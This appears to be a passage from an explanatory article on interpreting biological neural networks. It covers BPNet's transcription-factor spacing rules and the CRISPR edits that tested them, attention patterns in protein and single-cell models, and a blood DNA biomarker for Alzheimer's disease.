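These copies would have misled anyone who looked for spacing rules by counting how often each distance between motifs occurs. If a retrotransposon contains two motifs 40 letters apart, every copy adds another pair at that distance, whether or not the distance affects binding. Avsec and colleagues looked at the most frequent 1% of distances and found that 83% of them came from one group of retrotransposons.

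Instead of counting, they used BPNet to run simulated experiments:

1. Put motif A into random DNA and record how strongly BPNet predicts that its factor will bind there (h_A).
2. Add motif B at a distance of d letters and record the new prediction for motif A (h_AB).
3. Divide the second number by the first to get the effect of B on A:

effect of B on A = h_AB / h_A

4. Repeat this for other distances, and then swap the roles of A and B.

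An effect of 1.5 would mean motif B makes the predicted binding at motif A 50% stronger. The team corrected h_AB for binding that spilled over from motif B.

BPNet predicted that Nanog binds more strongly when another Nanog motif or a Sox2 motif is nearby, especially within 35 DNA letters. This effect rose and fell about every 10.5 letters, which is one full turn of the double helix, so motifs seem to strengthen binding most when they are on the same side of the DNA. A Nanog motif didn't strengthen the predicted binding of Sox2. A combined Oct4–Sox2 motif strengthened the predicted binding of other factors from as far as 150 letters away. Five versions of BPNet, trained on different parts of the data, gave similar results.

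These are facts about BPNet's whole function, like the property descriptors that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend. The team could learn the rules without deciding what any hidden unit stands for.

### Testing the rules in living cells

The team then used CRISPR, a gene-editing method, on a region that contained both a Sox2 motif and a Nanog motif. In some cells they changed two letters of the Sox2 motif, and in others they changed two letters of the Nanog motif. They made three independent cell lines for each edit and measured binding again. The results matched BPNet's predictions:

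| Edit | Effect on Sox2 binding | Effect on Nanog binding |
|---|---|---|
| Sox2 motif | Disappeared at the motif | Almost disappeared near the edit and fell at the Nanog motif |
| Nanog motif | No noticeable change | Disappeared at the motif and fell nearby |

This experiment makes BPNet one of the strongest cases in this area, because the team intervened on the target system. Damaging the Sox2 motif reduced Nanog binding, but damaging the Nanog motif did not affect Sox2 binding. If BPNet had learned only that Sox2 and Nanog tend to bind in the same places, it would have given no reason to expect this asymmetry, because a correlation is symmetrical. For this region, then, there is good evidence that what BPNet learned is both true and explanatory, since the Sox2 motif is part of the reason that Nanog binds there.

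One weakness is that the region was on chromosome 10, which the team didn't hold out of training. BPNet had probably trained on the region's normal sequence, so predicting binding in unedited cells was not a hard test. But the edited sequences were not in its training data.

The edits left several claims untested:

- **Spacing.** The edits destroyed motifs but didn't move them, so they didn't directly test the 10.5-letter rhythm.
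- **Generality.** The team edited only one region, which they had chosen partly because Nanog already bound there in a periodic pattern.
- **Other rules.** Neither edit tested the long-range effect of the Oct4–Sox2 motif, or any rule for Klf4.
- **Mechanism.** Sox2 might help Nanog bind because the two proteins touch. Avsec and colleagues also suggest that the rhythm could arise because Nanog prefers the exposed side of DNA that is wrapped around other proteins. This is what Jensen calls mechanism uncertainty.

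Inserting letters between the two motifs would test the rhythm directly. Five extra letters would turn one motif about halfway round the helix from the other, and ten or eleven would bring it nearly back to where it started. If the helix matters, Nanog binding should fall with five extra letters and recover with ten. If only distance matters, binding should be weaker with ten than with five.

In the mouse genome, the Nanog motifs that BPNet identified tend to be separated by multiples of about 10.5 letters, and measured Nanog binding is stronger at those distances. Avsec and colleagues treat this as further evidence for the rhythm, but it is only partly independent of BPNet. To count as a motif, a stretch of DNA needed a high contribution score as well as the right letters. If BPNet gives higher scores to motifs at the favoured distances, it will find more of them there, even if the letters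 have no such pattern. BPNet did not produce the binding measurements, but it was trained on them.

The team also tested what a hidden layer contains. Other researchers had removed Oct4 or Sox2 from cells and measured which stretches of DNA became less accessible. A linear model predicted these changes better from the activations of BPNet's last convolutional layer than from the motifs alone. The layer therefore contains more information than the motifs do about an experiment that BPNet wasn't trained on. The test only detects this extra information, and the team didn't establish what it is about.

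*Widespread low-affinity motifs enhance chromatin accessibility and regulatory potential in mESCs*, a later study of the same kind of cell, trained one network on binding and another on DNA accessibility. The accessibility network found the expected motifs for Oct4, Sox2, Klf4 and a fifth factor, Zic3, but not for Nanog. This result, from a different kind of measurement, modestly supports BPNet's account, in which the Oct4–Sox2 motif opens up the DNA and Nanog mostly follows.

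### Known labels in protein models

Protein language models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, much as other language models learn from text. In their work on the InterPLM system, Simon and Zou (2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for biological concepts inside ESM-2, a protein language model whose features match binding sites recorded in biological databases.

Researchers have found similar matches in attention, the part of a transformer that controls how much each position in a sequence draws on the others. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of machine learning for interpreting genetic variants, reports results for individual attention heads, the units that calculate attention. In some heads, up to 63% of the strongest links joined amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. Up to 51% of attention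 went to binding sites, against a background rate of 4.8%. One head gave 64% of its attention to sites where cells chemically modify the finished protein, against 0.8%.

These differences are far too large to be due to chance, and evolution gives an independent reason to expect them. When two amino acids touch in a folded protein, a change in one often favours a compensating change in the other. Linking amino acids that touch can therefore help a model predict missing ones. But the review warns that attention may only be correlated with structure, and that the model may not rely on structure for its predictions. The figures support detection and give some support to content, but they don't settle whether the model uses the structure.

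Biologists can also learn only a limited amount from a feature that matches a database. Suppose a database marks 100 positions in a set of proteins as binding zinc, and a feature is active at 90 of them and at 10 others. If laboratory tests showed that those 10 others also bind zinc, biologists would have found ten new zinc-binding positions, which could be very useful. But they already knew that some positions bind zinc, and they would have learned nothing about how proteins do it.

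To discover a mechanism, researchers have to find out what would happen if something changed. For example, they might replace one amino acid and see whether the protein still binds zinc. Neither a database of binding sites nor a feature that reproduces it can show this.

A study of nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, comes closer. In *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, researchers adapted a protein model to predict the temperature at which a nanobody loses its shape. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find features associated with high temperatures. Some features picked out known sources of stability, such as disulfide bonds, which link two parts of a protein. Others picked out amino acids that nobody had connected to stability before.

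The study rightly calls these amino acids candidates. The known sources of stability act as a check on the method, but the model could have linked an amino acid to high temperatures just because it is common in a family of nanobodies that are stable for some other reason. Replacing the amino acid and measuring the temperature again would test this. Replacing amino acids that the features don't pick out would serve as a control, because almost any change might make a protein a little less stable.

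### Genes that rise and fall together

Single-cell models such as Geneformer and scGPT learn from measurements of how active each gene is in individual cells. Biologists hope these models will learn which genes control which others. Attention seems a natural place to look for these relationships because it links genes in pairs.

In the study that Posner and colleagues cite, however, attention reflected *co-expression*, or genes being active together, rather than control. A small example shows why the difference matters. Suppose gene A switches on genes B and C, which have no effect on each other, and A is active in half of all cells. B and C are then always active in the same cells, so a model could reasonably learn a strong link between them. Among cells where B is inactive, C is never active:

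P(C active | B inactive) = 0

Now suppose a researcher switches off B in every cell. Gene A carries on as before, so C stays active in half of them:

P(C active | researcher switches off B) = 1/2

Someone who read the link between B and C as control would expect C to go silent.

Posner and colleagues also cite a study that tested whether single-cell models could predict the effects of deliberately changing the activity of particular genes. The models did no better than simpler baselines. This is stronger evidence than the attention study, since a model that had learned which genes control which should do well on such a test. Neither result proves that the models contain no information about gene control. The information could be somewhere other than in attention, and the models might not use it to make these predictions.

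In both protein and single-cell models, attention seems to follow things that occur together, so their different results are weak evidence that only the protein models have learned real biology. Physical contact is one well-understood reason for amino acids to vary together, and biologists can check it against known structures. Genes can be active together for many reasons, including a shared controller, the type of cell or its stage of growth. If researchers had compared attention in the single-cell models with a database of co-expressed genes, they might have reported a success.

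Avsec and colleagues also trained BPNet on correlations, in this case between DNA sequences and protein binding, but they were in a better position to draw causal conclusions. A cell's DNA sequence is largely fixed before proteins bind to it, so binding can't have put the motif there. When two genes are measured at the same moment, by contrast, either could control the other, or a third could control both. Avsec and colleagues still needed the edits to show that the Sox2 motif itself mattered, rather than something else that often occurs near it.

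### A biomarker for Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire and the biotechnology company Prima Mente reported a biomarker for Alzheimer's disease. They found it by interpreting a model of *cell-free DNA*, the fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. A biomarker is a measurable sign of a disease but not necessarily a cause, so a claim like this can be true and useful to doctors without reaching the explanation step.

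A claim about a marker is also easier to test than a claim about a mechanism. Once researchers can define a marker without referring to the network, they can measure it directly in new blood samples. They can then check, as Mignan and Broccardo did, whether something simpler works just as well. For Alzheimer's disease, the obvious alternative is age. If the patients in a study are ten years older on average than the healthy volunteers, any property of blood that changes with age will help tell the two groups apart, so the marker has to distinguish patients from healthy people of the same age.

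Sample handling can also create a false marker. Blood cells break down in a stored tube and release their DNA. Suppose a memory clinic stores its patients' blood for a day, while a research centre processes its volunteers' blood immediately. A network could learn to recognise stored blood, and researchers who interpreted it would find a difference in the DNA that was real but unrelated to the disease. Tests on new patients and volunteers from the same two places would seem to confirm the marker.

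Independent replication is especially important because the report comes from the developers. Another team would need to use samples from other clinics, handle them all in the same way, and fix the marker's definition before looking at the diagnoses. If the marker still worked, that would be strong evidence for the truth step, but it would not show whether the DNA came from dying brain cells, an immune response, or the effects of patients' drugs. To find out, researchers could trace which tissues the fragments came from and follow healthy people for years to see whether the marker appears before the first symptoms and any treatment.
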